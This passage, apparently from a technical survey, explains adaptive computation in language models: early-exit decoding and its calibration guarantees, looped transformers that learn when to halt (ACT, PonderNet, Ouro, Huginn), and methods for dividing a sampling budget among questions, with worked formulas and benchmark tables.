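Neither version guarantees that an answer is correct. If the full model mistranslates a sentence and the early-exit model copies the mistake, the two agree perfectly. The guarantee also covers only the average across inputs, so a disagreement of 0.1 could mean that nine texts are identical and the tenth is completely different. It assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the calibration prompts. A threshold set on news articles has no guarantee for legal contracts, or for next year's news if the writing has changed. Up to one calibration in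 twenty may also produce a threshold that breaks the limit, and the user can't tell which one.

### A less cautious way to set the threshold

Jazbec, Timans and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fast yet Safe* that CALM's test is stricter than it needs to be. For each threshold, their method computes an upper limit on the true loss that holds with a stated probability. It then picks the lowest threshold such that the limits there and at every higher threshold are within the tolerance. Unlike CALM, the method assumes that the average loss never rises from one exit to the next. Predictions for individual inputs may still get worse with depth, as they often did in the image networks that Kaya and colleagues studied.

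On CALM's own summarising and question-answering models, Jazbec and colleagues' method saved more computation than CALM's procedure under the same guarantee. They used 100 or 1,000 calibration examples, compared with about 8,000 in the original experiments, and the advantage was largest with 100. The method saves more partly because it gives credit when stopping early corrects an answer that the full model gets wrong. Suppose that, out of ten inputs, stopping early makes two answers wrong and corrects one. The net loss is 0.1, but CALM's procedure counts the corrected answer as zero, so its loss is 0.2.

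They also tested a weaker guarantee, which keeps the loss within the tolerance on average over many possible calibration sets, though not necessarily for the one used. It requires the measured loss to be slightly below the tolerance. With 100 examples, a tolerance of 5% and a maximum loss of 1 per example, the measured loss must be no more than 4.05%. On ImageNet, with 100 calibration images and four different early-exit networks, the weaker guarantee allowed the networks to use about 61% fewer layers on average, compared with about 46% for the stronger one. The gap narrowed with 1,000 images. Both guarantees apply only to average loss, and neither holds if the inputs change.

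### Fewer opportunities in newer models

CALM's oracle needed less than a fifth of T5's decoder layers. Larger models without a separate encoder seem to leave less room for savings. *LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) gave Llama 1 7B a programming exercise and recorded the token that each of its 32 layers would have produced. On average, the predicted token stopped changing after 23.45 layers, so a perfect exit rule that took no computation itself could save at most 26% of the model's computation. Some easy tokens came late, such as the "for" at the start of a loop, which took all 32 layers. Another token, "range", appeared at layer 7, was replaced between layers 22 and 26, and then came back. These results come from a single prompt, so the 26% is only an illustration.

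In March 2026, Wei, Du and colleagues published a broader comparison, *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*. They took 100 prompts from each of four benchmarks and measured how similar each layer's token scores were to the last layer's. For each layer, they used a weighted geometric mean to combine this similarity with the share of layers skipped by exiting there. They then averaged the results into one score per model for its suitability for early exit.

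They also ran an exit rule with hindsight. It stopped each token at the first layer whose scores were similar enough to the final ones, with the cutoff chosen to skip as many layers as possible while losing at most five points of accuracy. The tests were MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Model | Suitability score | Layers skipped, MMLU | Layers skipped, GSM8K |
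|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.47 | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.36 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.51 | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.59 | 7.26% | 4.48% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that newer models are less suited to early exit, probably because better training leaves fewer layers redundant. The trend holds for the Llama family, but Qwen's score rose from 0.36 to 0.51 between its second and third generations, and GPT-OSS-20B, from 2025, scored highest of all. The score is only a rough guide to how much computation early exit saves, since Qwen3 8B scored almost the same as Llama 2 7B but skipped far fewer layers.

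Comparisons between versions of the same model are better evidence that training matters. Successive checkpoints of Pythia-12B became less suitable for stopping early as training went on, and their middle layers differed more from the final output. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen3 4B was also less suitable than the untuned one. Larger models tended to score higher. Wei and colleagues report that ordinary dense models are more suitable than mixture-of-experts models, but they compared only one model of each type, and GPT-OSS-20B is itself a mixture of experts.

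The tiny savings in the table are for models that weren't trained to exit early, under a rule that compares the whole list of token scores. A rule that requires only that the top token stay the same could stop earlier. Training a model to exit early also helps. The LayerSkip version of Llama 3 8B scored 0.54, compared with 0.46 for the original.

### The missing KV cache

A laxer test of this kind gave a far more promising result for a recent small model. *River-LLM* (Shen and Zou, 2026) added trained exit layers to Llama 3.2 1B and found, for each token, the shallowest exit that predicted the same token as the final layer. Stopping there would make the model 3.3 times as fast on GSM8K, with a 6% drop in accuracy. This theoretical speedup assumes that deciding when to stop and filling the gaps in the KV cache take no time.

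Filling the gaps takes a lot of computation. Shen and Zou describe four existing remedies. The system can run an earlier token through its missing layers when a later token goes deeper, but this gives up much of the saving in long texts. It can forbid any token to go deeper than the one before it, so that the gaps don't matter, but a hard token late in the answer then cannot get the layers it needs. It can copy the earlier token's output upwards, as CALM does, and accept some error. Or it can hide the earlier token from the layers that lack its entries, which damages quality so much that tokens have to run deeper to compensate. When Shen and Zou timed all four on Llama 3.2 1B at similar accuracy, none came close to the theoretical speedup.

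When a token leaves the main model early in River-LLM, it goes through compressed copies of the remaining layers instead of skipping them. The copies' weights take up 4 bits each instead of 16. The copies run about 2.4 times as fast as the originals and write their keys and values into the same cache, so the cache has no gaps. A token leaves once a layer's output is similar enough to its input, because that similarity predicts how much error the copies will introduce.

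River-LLM ran 1.53 to 2.16 times as fast as the original on four models, handling one request at a time. Most of that speed comes from the compression. On GSM8K, tokens in Llama 3.1 8B left the original layers after about 3 of 32:

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Speedup | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00× | 78.2% |
| River-LLM | 1.78× | 74.4% |
| Every layer compressed | 1.88× | 69.8% |

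Running a few layers at full precision recovered 4.6 points of accuracy with a small loss of speed. With a better compression method, AWQ, the advantage shrank to 1.1 points (77.3% versus 76.2%), so the benefit of deciding token by token depends on how crude the compression is.

### Drafting with early layers and checking with late ones

LayerSkip accepts that early exits will sometimes be wrong and has the remaining layers check them. It begins with training that makes early layers better at predicting tokens. At each training step, the system drops some layers at random. The first layer always runs, the last has the highest dropout rate, and the rate for a layer l out of L, counting from 0, is

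rate = maximum rate × (2^(l/(L−1)) − 1)

so a layer halfway up has about 41% of the maximum. This discourages the model from leaving its decisions to the last layers. Training also teaches the model's output classifier to read every layer. Doing this for all layers at every step slowed training and made the last layer less accurate, so Elhoushi and colleagues train on a rotating subset or add the layers gradually.

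The model's first few layers draft several tokens one after another, and the remaining layers then process the draft in parallel. The system keeps the drafted tokens before the first one that differs from the full model's choice, replaces that one with the full model's token and starts a new draft from there. The output is the same as the full model's. Every token in the final text has been through all the layers, so the KV cache has no gaps. The checking pass also reuses the cache entries created during drafting.

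The speedup comes from fetching the later layers' weights less often. Suppose a 32-layer model drafts four tokens with its first 8 layers. Drafting fetches 4 × 8 = 32 layers' worth of weights, and checking all four tokens fetches the other 24 layers once, for 56 in total. Ordinary decoding would fetch 128 for four tokens. If all four drafts are right, the model writes 2.3 times as fast. If the second is wrong, the round yields two tokens and the model writes 1.14 times as fast. If the first is wrong, the round yields one token and takes longer than ordinary decoding.

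Elhoushi and colleagues report speedups of up to 2.16 times on summarising, 1.82 times on coding and 2.0 times on turning requests into structured commands. The model runs faster but performs at least as many operations as before, because every accepted token still goes through every layer and the work on rejected drafts is wasted. Running time still depends on the input, because predictable text yields longer runs of correct drafts.

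### Early exits in a batch

The speedups of CALM and River-LLM come from handling one request at a time, whereas a busy service handles dozens together. As the twelve-layer example showed, the whole batch almost never wants to exit at the same layer. Liu and colleagues measured what happens when a batch must act as one. They took the LayerSkip version of Llama-2-13B, put an exit after layer 15 of 40, set the threshold so that about half of the tokens would exit and ran 64 requests at once. The second test, BBH, is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks:

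| Exit rule | Tokens exiting, BBH | Accuracy, BBH | Accuracy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early exit | none | 46.8% | 26.4% |
| Each request on its own | 50% | 43.0% | 21.6% |
| Batch exits if all tokens agree | 0.1% | 46.2% | 25.2% |
| Batch exits if most tokens agree | 92% | 13.2% | 3.2% |

Requiring a unanimous vote to exit early eliminates nearly all early exits. With a majority vote, 28% of the BBH tokens exit early even though their own exit rule would have continued the computation, and the resulting errors become part of the context for all later tokens.

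Letting each token decide for itself preserves accuracy but may save little time, because any token that continues makes the hardware fetch the deep layers' weights. On Llama-2-70B, dropping the finished tokens from each step gained at most 7%. Liu's system, DREX, makes unfinished tokens wait at the exit layer and runs the deep layers once every few steps for all of them together. If a share p of tokens exits at a fraction r of the depth, and the deep layers run every k steps, then the speedup is

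(1 − p^k) / (1 − p) × 1 / (1 + (k − 1)r)

provided that fetching weights takes up all the time. The first factor is the average number of tokens that each request produces in k steps, given that a request pauses once one of its tokens has to wait. The second is the cost of those steps compared with one full pass. With p = 0.9, r = 0.25 and k = 7, each request produces 5.2 tokens for the price of 2.5 full passes, a speedup of 2.1. A single request decoded alone could reach 3.1, so about a third of the speedup goes on waiting.

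DREX recovers part of this by letting a waiting request continue from the exit layer's best guess, which the next deep pass checks, much as in LayerSkip. With 90% of tokens exiting at a quarter of the depth and 40% of the guesses correct, DREX reached 2.22 to 2.24 times the normal throughput on Llama-2-70B. Liu and colleagues set those percentages with a random rule, so the experiment measures the serving system's speed but not the quality of the text. The waiting also makes the output less steady, and on the same model the longest pauses between tokens typically grew to as much as 2.6 times their normal length.

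None of the real early-exit models tested could exit so often without a large loss of quality. Their early exits lowered scores on GSM8K by up to 33 points. DREX itself added no detectable loss in 40 of 42 comparisons with the same model serving one request at a time, and did slightly better in the other two. Summaries lost much less quality. With the threshold set so that about 1% of exited tokens would differ from the full model's choice, DREX ran 1.58 to 1.91 times as fast and stayed within 1.4 points of the full model on ROUGE-2, another overlap measure.

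A limit on wrong tokens is much weaker than CALM's limit on whole texts. If 50 tokens in a solution exit early and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, there is about a 40% chance that at least one is wrong. One changed word may not matter in a summary, but it can make the answer to a calculation wrong.

Whether to trust early exits or check every token also depends on how busy the hardware is. Liu and colleagues compared DREX with EAGLE, which attaches a small drafting network to a model and has the full model check each draft. Checking adds little time in small batches, where loading the weights takes most of the time, but the extra arithmetic slows down large ones. On summaries, EAGLE was faster with 16 requests, while DREX's speedup was 9% to 63% larger when requests filled the memory. On passages from books, where fewer tokens could exit early, EAGLE stayed 7% to 36% ahead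 on the 13B and 70B models.

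## Looped language models that learn when to halt

A network can also vary its depth by running the same layers repeatedly and learning when to stop. Graves (2016) introduced this idea for recurrent networks in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries an internal state from each item to the next. It ordinarily updates this state once per item, but with Adaptive Computation Time (ACT) it can update the state several times before moving on, depending on the item.

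### Halting values that add up

After each update, a small added unit computes a halting value h between 0 and 1 from the current state. As with the image patches in A-ViT, processing stops once the total is almost 1, at the first update N for which

h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N ≥ 1 − ε

Here ε is a small constant, 0.01 in the experiments, that makes it possible to stop after a single update. The halting values also serve as weights. Each update before the last has its own halting value as its weight, and the last has the remainder,

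R = 1 − (h₁ + … + h_{N−1})

so the weights add up to 1. The network's answer is the weighted average of the outputs after each update. It averages the states in the same way before it reads the next item.

If updates cost nothing, the network tends to go on for as long as it can. Training therefore adds a time penalty for each item, with a weight τ that the engineer chooses:

loss = prediction error + τ × (N + R)

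Suppose that the network must give the probability that the answer to some question is "yes", and that it produces these values:

| Update | Halting value | Running total | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The total passes 0.99 at the third update, so N = 3 and R = 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The answer is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.70, and the time penalty is 3.3τ.

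The penalty includes the remainder R because training works through small changes, which alter R but usually leave N, a whole number, the same. If training raises the second halting value from 0.5 to 0.6, R falls to 0.2 and the penalty to 3.2τ. Once the first two values add up to 0.99, the network stops after two updates. The last halting value gets no training signal because the remainder replaces it.

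Graves tested ACT on parity, where the network takes a list of 64 numbers and outputs whether it contains an odd number of ones. Without ACT, the network was wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. With ACT and a τ of 0.03 or less, the average error was below 5%. Results depended heavily on τ, and Graves offers no obvious way to choose it. ACT brought no large gain when the network predicted Wikipedia text one character at a time, but the network used more updates at spaces between words and at the ends of sentences, where the next character is hard to guess.

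Averaging the outputs can also let a network keep computing with little penalty. When Graves penalised the expected number of updates instead of N + R, the networks put nearly all the weight on the first update but kept computing, and made the numbers in the last output so large that it dominated the average.

### A probability for each stopping point

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, replaced the running total with a probability distribution. At each step n, the network gives the probability λₙ of stopping there if it hasn't stopped already. The probability of stopping at exactly step n is then

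pₙ = λₙ × (1 − λ₁) × … × (1 − λₙ₋₁)

With 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 again, the network stops at the first step with probability 0.2, at the second with 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and at the third with 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. The other 0.16 belongs to later steps. The loss is

loss = Σ pₙ × (error of step n's own answer) + β × KL(p ‖ prior)

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is 0 when they are identical. The engineer chooses the prior, which has the same chance of stopping at every step. A chance of 0.2, for example, means five steps on average. After each step, the trained network randomly decides whether to stop, with probability λₙ of stopping, and if it stops, it returns that step's answer.

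This is easier to train than ACT for several reasons. The loss scores each step's answer separately, so each answer is trained to be used on its own, whereas ACT trains only the average. The expected number of steps changes smoothly with every λ, so training doesn't need a stand-in like ACT's remainder. The prior keeps some probability on every number of steps, which stops the network from settling on one too soon, and the prior's setting is easy to interpret.

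On parity, PonderNet failed only when the prior allowed about one step. With a prior of ten steps, it learned to use about three. ACT solved the task at only a few values of τ, and its results at those values varied widely between runs. Banino and colleagues also trained both methods on lists with up to 48 non-zero entries and tested them on lists with 49 to 96. PonderNet was almost always right and raised its average to five steps, while ACT did no better than guessing.

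*Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) reports that training a PonderNet-style method on binary addition was unstable, and that the method often ended up stopping at nearly the same point every time.

### Ouro and Huginn

A looped language model applies this kind of repetition to a transformer. *Depth-Adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) divides such a model into three parts: a prelude that processes each token once, a core of shared layers that runs several times, and a coda that turns the result into a prediction. More loops make the model deeper without adding parameters. The extra reasoning produces no text, which makes it hard to monitor.

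Ouro and Huginn, both from 2025, are the main examples. Ouro 1.4B has 24 layers, all in the core, and runs them up to four times, for up to 96 layer passes. Huginn 3.5B has two layers in the prelude, four in the core and two in the coda. With 16 loops, it makes 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68 layer passes.

Ouro has a trained gate that gives a stopping probability after each loop, as in PonderNet. It stops looping on a token once the running total of pₙ reaches a threshold. Huginn has no trained gate and stops when another loop barely changes the result.

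### A fixed number of places

With halting, the total computation for a text is unknown until the model has processed it. Mixture-of-Depths (2024) fixes the total in advance. A router scores the tokens at a given block of layers, the highest-scoring ones go through the block, and the others skip it. Mixture-of-Recursions (2025) applies the same kind of selection to looped models, and in one version only the top-scoring tokens go on to the next loop.

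Suppose that a text has 1,000 tokens, and that the second loop has places for 500 of them and the third for 250. The model then applies its core to single tokens 1,750 times, instead of the 3,000 needed to run every token through all three loops. This total is fixed, which makes memory and time easy to plan, but the system can't use more computation on a harder text. If 800 tokens would benefit from a second loop, 300 of them don't get one, and if only 100 would, the loop also processes 400 that don't benefit. Choosing tokens by comparing them with each other is also a problem when the model generates text, because later tokens don't exist yet, so the system has to predict whether each token would have been chosen.

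### Average loops and the cost of a batch

The halting head is the small added layer that gives the stopping probabilities. Researchers usually report the computation it saves as an average number of loops per token. Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, tested whether this average reflects the computation actually used. They trained more than 100 models from scratch at Apple, with 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters and usually a maximum of eight loops.

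The average that a head predicts can be far below the number of loops that a token runs. In one example, a token's stopping probabilities average 3.7 loops, but 18% of the probability is on the eighth loop. If the exit rule waits for a running total of 90%, the total is only 82% after seven loops, so the token runs all eight. A batch costs more again if it runs until its slowest token stops. For models with 370 million parameters, Wu and colleagues found:

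| How training scores the loops | Loops predicted | Loops run per token | Loops run by a batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weighted average of all loops, similar to ACT | 3.7 | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| Every loop separately, as in PonderNet, with a strong prior | 4.1 | 2.8 | 4.4 |

The first model used a threshold of 90% and the second used 30%. Lowering the first model's threshold made it stop earlier but also made its predictions much worse, because training had never scored the predictions it made after stopping early. Wu and colleagues measured prediction error in bits per byte of text, and their smallest and largest models differed by 0.24. At about three loops, the first model's error was 1.28, compared with 1.11 for a looped model that had no halting head and ran three loops on every token.

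Scoring every loop separately worked only with a strong prior. With a weak prior, the model ran more than six of the eight loops per token, even at a threshold of 5%. The head's probabilities weight the errors in training, so training mostly improves the loops to which the head already gives high probability.

With the strong prior, the second model beat the model without a head by 0.022 bits per byte when both ran 2.8 loops. But a batch of 32 ran 4.4 loops, and at that depth the lead was only 0.001, or 0.003 at 770 million parameters. In batches of 32, the second model ran 1.6 times as fast as it did with all eight loops. It would have run about 2.3 times as fast if every token had used the average number of loops.

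The prelude and coda also limit the speedup. In these models, the prelude, core and coda have equal numbers of layers, so a full run passes through ten blocks of layers and a single-loop run passes through three. Even stopping every token after one loop made the models only about three times as fast.

Wu and colleagues also tested how much of the lead came from giving the right tokens more loops. In the 140-million-parameter model, they randomly shuffled the exit rule's loop counts among tokens. This made the model worse by 0.008 bits per byte, about two-fifths of the lead. The rule's choices were useful but far from ideal, because they matched how hard a token was more closely than how much it gained from extra loops. In the 370-million-parameter model, the hardest fifth of tokens got the most loops, 3.2 on average, but the middle fifth gained about three times as much from extra loops.

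Decoding one sequence at a time avoids the wait for the slowest token, but a token that stops early leaves gaps in the KV cache. With these gaps, the 370-million-parameter model did worse than the one without a head. Filling the gaps with the keys and values from the token's last loop restored nearly all of the lead. A looped model can reuse them this way because every loop uses the same layers.

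In the hardest comparison, the halting model only tied with a model trained to run exactly three loops, at both 370 and 770 million parameters. There was little to gain anyway, since at 140 million parameters a model trained to run three loops was only 0.02 bits per byte worse than one trained to run eight.

Extra loops matter much more in Ouro. Its released code runs all four loops for every token and then picks one loop's output, which saves no computation, but Wu and colleagues calculated what stopping early would save. At a threshold that left the 2.6-billion-parameter model's predictions almost unchanged, tokens would need an average of 3.55 loops, but a batch of 32 would need 3.96, reducing the saving from about a tenth to about 1%. At a much lower threshold, tokens would average 2.44 loops, and predictions were 0.30 bits per byte better than when the same average depth was assigned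 without regard to the token, so Ouro's gate is good at finding the tokens that need more loops. However, a batch of 32 would still run 3.6 loops at this threshold, which reduces the gate's advantage over a fixed depth to about 0.01 bits per byte.

### Refilling the batch between loops

Unlike ordinary early-exit models, looped models can avoid waiting for the slowest token in a batch. All loops use the same weights, so one batch can hold tokens at different loops. When a token stops, a token from another sequence can take its place. Schwethelm and colleagues built a complete serving system this way and call the method continuous depth batching. Mixture-of-Recursions had reported measurements of a similar scheme earlier, but they excluded the time spent processing prompts, scheduling and updating the KV cache.

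The scheduler can't assemble the next batch until the gate has computed which tokens will stop, and the hardware would sit idle in the meantime. Schwethelm and colleagues therefore trained a gate for Ouro that predicts each exit one loop ahead. This had almost no effect on accuracy, but every token must now run at least two loops.

On three collections of requests, Ouro 1.4B produced 1.32 to 1.53 times as many tokens per second with early exits as with all four loops, which was 96% to 99% of the most that early exits could have saved. Huginn reached 1.30 to 1.37 times its full-depth speed, and it usually did better when the batch shrank as tokens stopped than when new tokens replaced them. Half of its layers are outside the looped core, so preparing a replacement token takes much more work than in Ouro.

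These speedups are relative to running every loop. Running every token for three of Ouro's four loops would already be up to 1.33 times as fast with ordinary batching, so adaptive depth has to be more accurate than fixed depth at the same average depth to be worth using. Schwethelm and colleagues found that it was on GSM8K, for both models and at every average depth. Ouro performed well until the average fell below about 2.5 of its four loops, and Huginn until it fell below about eight of 16.

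The two studies mostly measured different things, although this result seems to contradict Wu and colleagues. In Wu and colleagues' study, batches wait for their slowest token, and refilling was not tested. Refilling removes that wait, but the average number of loops still limits the saving. The measures of quality also differ, because GSM8K counts only the final answer, whereas bits per byte reflects every change in the probability of the correct next token. A model can therefore skip many loops without losing accuracy on GSM8K even though its text predictions get worse.

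The studies also used different baselines. Schwethelm and colleagues compared adaptive depth with the same model stopped early, while Wu's halting model tied with one trained for the shorter run. Neither study compared Ouro with a version trained to run only two or three loops, so it is unclear whether Ouro would keep its advantage over such a version.

### Choosing exits or shaping the training

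A PonderNet-style gate determines when the model stops looping, and during training its probabilities also determine how much each loop's error counts. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) separated these two functions in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*. They trained small models with up to six loops to evaluate arithmetic expressions with up to ten operations. Some models had a learned gate. Others had no gate, and each loop's error had a fixed weight in training, such as 30% for the first loop, 21% for the second and 15% for the third. After training, Popescu and colleagues gave the models without a gate a simple rule that stops the looping when the gap between the two highest answer scores is large enough.

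| Model | Average loops needed for 95% accuracy | Average loops needed for 98% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, simple rule | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Learned gate with one layer | 2.8 | not reached |
| Learned gate with two layers | 3.6 | not reached |

To find out whether the gates were halting at the wrong loop or had harmed the training, Popescu and colleagues froze the finished models and trained new gates on them. The new gates stopped early with little loss of accuracy on a model trained with fixed weights, but a new gate did no better than the old one on a model trained together with a gate. The problem was therefore mainly in what the loops had learned. In one pair of models they timed, the model trained with fixed weights got every answer right after six loops, while the one trained with a gate got 76% right.

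This fits Wu's finding about priors. A strong prior keeps the gate's probabilities close to a fixed distribution, so training with it resembles training with fixed weights.

Ouro's developers partly separated the two jobs. They first trained the gate together with the model, then froze the model and trained the gate to predict whether another loop would reduce the error. Popescu and colleagues compared this gate with simple stopping rules on six benchmarks and two sizes of Ouro. The best simple rule was more accurate than the gate in five of the 12 cases, used fewer loops in seven, and did both in three. Many of the differences were small and came from single runs, so the results don't show a clear winner.

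### How the choice of threshold changes the winner

Pagadala (2026), in *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, showed that how each method's threshold is chosen can reverse the result of comparisons like this. The study compared Ouro 1.4B's gate with a small added predictor trained to detect when further loops would no longer change the answer. It used multiple-choice questions, with one decision to stop per question.

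Pagadala chose thresholds on development data in two ways. The looser rule took the largest saving with a measured loss of at most one percentage point of accuracy. The stricter rule also required a statistical upper estimate of the loss to stay within one point, though without a formal guarantee like CALM's. On 4,750 new questions from three benchmarks, the average savings were:

| Rule for choosing the threshold | Loops saved, added predictor | Loops saved, Ouro's gate |
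|---|---|---|
| Looser | 33.7% | 35.9% |
| Stricter | 23.9% | 18.6% |

The looser rule's result means little, because five of its six combinations of method and benchmark lost more than one point of accuracy on the new questions. Under the stricter rule, the added predictor lost an average of 0.39 points and the gate 0.08, so some of the predictor's extra saving came from accepting more errors. Pagadala calculated all these savings from stored runs of the full model and did not measure running time.

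Stopping when the KL divergence between the answer probabilities of two successive loops is small worked as well as the added predictor and needed no training. Huginn's developers used a similar method for single tokens. Under the stricter threshold rule, the KL method saved 23.8% of the loops.

The added predictor was also less reliable on unfamiliar material. Social IQa, a set of questions about social situations, was not used to choose the thresholds. On this set, the predictor stopped after two loops on 1,785 of 1,930 questions, and accuracy fell by 3.3 points. Ouro's gate lost no accuracy there but saved only 2.8% of the loops.

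## Dividing a sampling budget among questions

Early exits and learned halting change how much computation happens within one run of a model. A system can also run an unmodified model several times on the same question. Language models usually pick each token at random from the likely ones, so each run, called a sample or an attempt, can follow different reasoning and reach a different answer. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one is right, but the system still has to choose which answer to return.

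Majority voting, also called self-consistency, returns the most frequent answer. It helps only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. Suppose a model gives just two different answers to a question, and the right one comes up 60% of the time. A vote among three samples is then right 64.8% of the time. If the right answer comes up only 40% of the time, voting lowers that to 35.2%.

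The alternative is to select the answer with a verifier, such as a proof checker or a test suite for a program. With a perfect verifier, one correct sample among a hundred is enough. Coverage is the share of questions with at least one correct sample, which equals the accuracy a system would have with a perfect verifier.

### What one more attempt is worth

Suppose that each attempt at a question succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The first k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The next attempt makes a difference only if they all failed and it succeeds, so it adds

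p(1 − p)^k

to the chance of at least one success. This gain shrinks with every attempt, quickly for easy questions and slowly for hard ones. After k attempts, it is largest for questions with p = 1/(k + 1). A first attempt therefore adds most on the easiest question, while a fourth adds most where p is 25%.

Now take 12 samples and three questions, with p = 0.9, 0.3 and 0.02:

| Samples for each question | Chance of solving p = 0.9 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.02 | Expected number solved |
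|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 99.99% | 76.0% | 7.8% | 1.84 |
| 2, 8, 2 | 99.0% | 94.2% | 4.0% | 1.97 |
| 2, 2, 8 | 99.0% | 51.0% | 14.9% | 1.65 |

The best fixed division gives 2 samples to the easy question, 8 to the middle one and 2 to the hard one. It comes from assigning samples one at a time, always to the question where the next one adds most. The first goes to the easy question, where it adds 0.9, and the next four go to the middle one (0.3, 0.21, 0.147 and 0.103). The easy question then gets its second (0.09), the middle one gets four more (0.072 down to 0.025), and the hard question gets the last two (about 0.02 each). No other division can do better, because each further sample on a question adds less than the one before.

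Giving the hardest question the most samples is therefore worse here than an equal split. It becomes the right rule when the budget is large. With 36 samples, the best division is 2, 9 and 25, because more samples on the first two questions would add almost nothing.

Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, surveyed 221 papers on dividing computation among inputs for language models and found at least 13 that give the hardest questions the most attempts. One of their rules gives every question enough attempts for a 95% chance of success, up to a cap. In the example above, it would want 9 attempts for the middle question and 149 for the hard one. Bae tested this rule on stored samples with an average budget of 16 attempts per question, and supplied the true value of p for every question. The comparison was with the best possible fixed division:

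| Model and test | Average p | Gain of the best division over an equal one | Share of that gain the rule achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, MATH | 1.3% | 8.4 points | 0% |
| Gemma-2B, MATH | 9.3% | 7.4 points | 13% |
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 26.8% | 6.3 points | 50% |
| Llama-3-70B, MATH | 47.9% | 7.6 points | 74% |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 76.8% | 1.9 points | 93% |

MATH is a set of competition problems. The rule worked when the budget was large relative to the difficulty. It achieved at least half of the possible gain wherever the average budget times the average p was 4 or more, and at most 13% of it wherever the product was 1.5 or less. The models tested are small and older. Because p is higher for a stronger model, a rule that fails for one model may be nearly right for its successor on the same test.

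### When a verifier can stop the sampling

Under a fixed division, the system draws every sample allotted to an easy question, even if the first is right. If a verifier checks each attempt as it arrives, the system can stop at the first correct answer and use the remaining samples on other questions. Instead of setting the number of attempts per question in advance, it only has to choose which unsolved question to try next.

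If every p is known, the system should always try the unsolved question with the highest p. With the same 12 samples, this solves 2.12 of the three questions on average. Taking turns among the unsolved questions solves 2.03, which is still better than the best fixed division.

In practice the system rarely knows p, and each failure is evidence that p is low. Suppose a question is equally likely to have p = 0.3 or p = 0.02. Its first attempt has a 16% chance of success. After two failures, the next attempt has an 11% chance, and after eight failures, 4%. If all questions look alike at the start, the one with the fewest failures is always the most promising, so choosing the most promising question each time amounts to taking turns. Bae compared turn-taking with three more elaborate rules, and without information about individual questions, none beat it by more than 0.3 points.

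The same rules did much better when Bae gave them the success rates of a related model on the same questions. For Pythia-1.4B on MATH, with an average of 16 attempts per question, the share of questions solved rose from about 14% to 27%. Such success rates are available when a developer reruns the same benchmark or training problems, but not for a new question from a user. Bae also asked Gemini and Claude to judge difficulty from the text of the problems. Their judgments had a rank correlation of only 0.36 to 0.40 with the Pythia models' success rates, and using the judgments gained at most 1.7 points. The rule Bae recommends needed a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4 just to match turn-taking.

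The verifier must also accept very few wrong answers. On four hard workloads, the gain from good information fell by about 40% when the verifier accepted 2% of wrong answers, and almost disappeared at 5%. At the 5% rate, a question that the model cannot solve has a 56% chance of being removed from the pool within 16 attempts because the verifier accepted a wrong answer. Rejecting 20% of correct answers did little harm, because the system can try again.

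### Stopping when the vote is settled

Many questions have no verifier, but a system can still stop once its samples agree. Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, introduced Adaptive-Consistency, which draws samples one at a time and stops when another answer is unlikely to overtake the leader. It looks only at the two most frequent answers, with v₁ and v₂ votes. If every split between the two is equally likely beforehand, the leader's true share of their votes has the distribution

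Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1)

and sampling stops when the probability that this share is above one half exceeds 95%. A unanimous vote stops after four samples, since 3–0 gives 93.8% and 4–0 gives 96.9%. With one dissenting vote, the leader needs six votes, and with two it needs eight.

Aggarwal and colleagues compared this with always drawing the full number of samples, on 17 datasets and three models:

| Type of task | Samples, full → adaptive | Accuracy, full → adaptive |
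|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40 → 13.8 | 73.2% → 73.1% |
| Commonsense | 40 → 15.8 | 66.0% → 65.8% |
| Symbolic reasoning | 40 → 13.1 | 72.8% → 72.8% |
| Writing code | 312.5 → 173.6 | 35.2% → 35.6% |

With a limit of 40 samples per question, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 10.0 on average. Vicuna-13B, a weaker model, needed 21.7 because its answers agreed less often. Much of the saving is possible because most questions need fewer than 40 votes, and a smaller fixed number would save samples too. Stronger evidence for adapting the number to each question is that Adaptive-Consistency was up to five points more accurate than majority voting with the same average number of samples.

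The test measures whether the vote is stable, not whether the leading answer is right. If a model makes the same mistake every time, sampling stops after four wrong answers. If its answers remain evenly split, sampling runs to the limit, even when more votes are unlikely to help. The test takes little computation and is still in use. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) alternates between reasoning in words and reasoning by writing a program, and uses the test alongside a check for agreement between the two.

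### Estimating difficulty or benefit in advance

Adaptive-Consistency sets the number of samples for each question separately, so the total number isn't known beforehand and samples saved on one question aren't used on another. In 2024, two groups instead allocated computation using an estimate made in advance.

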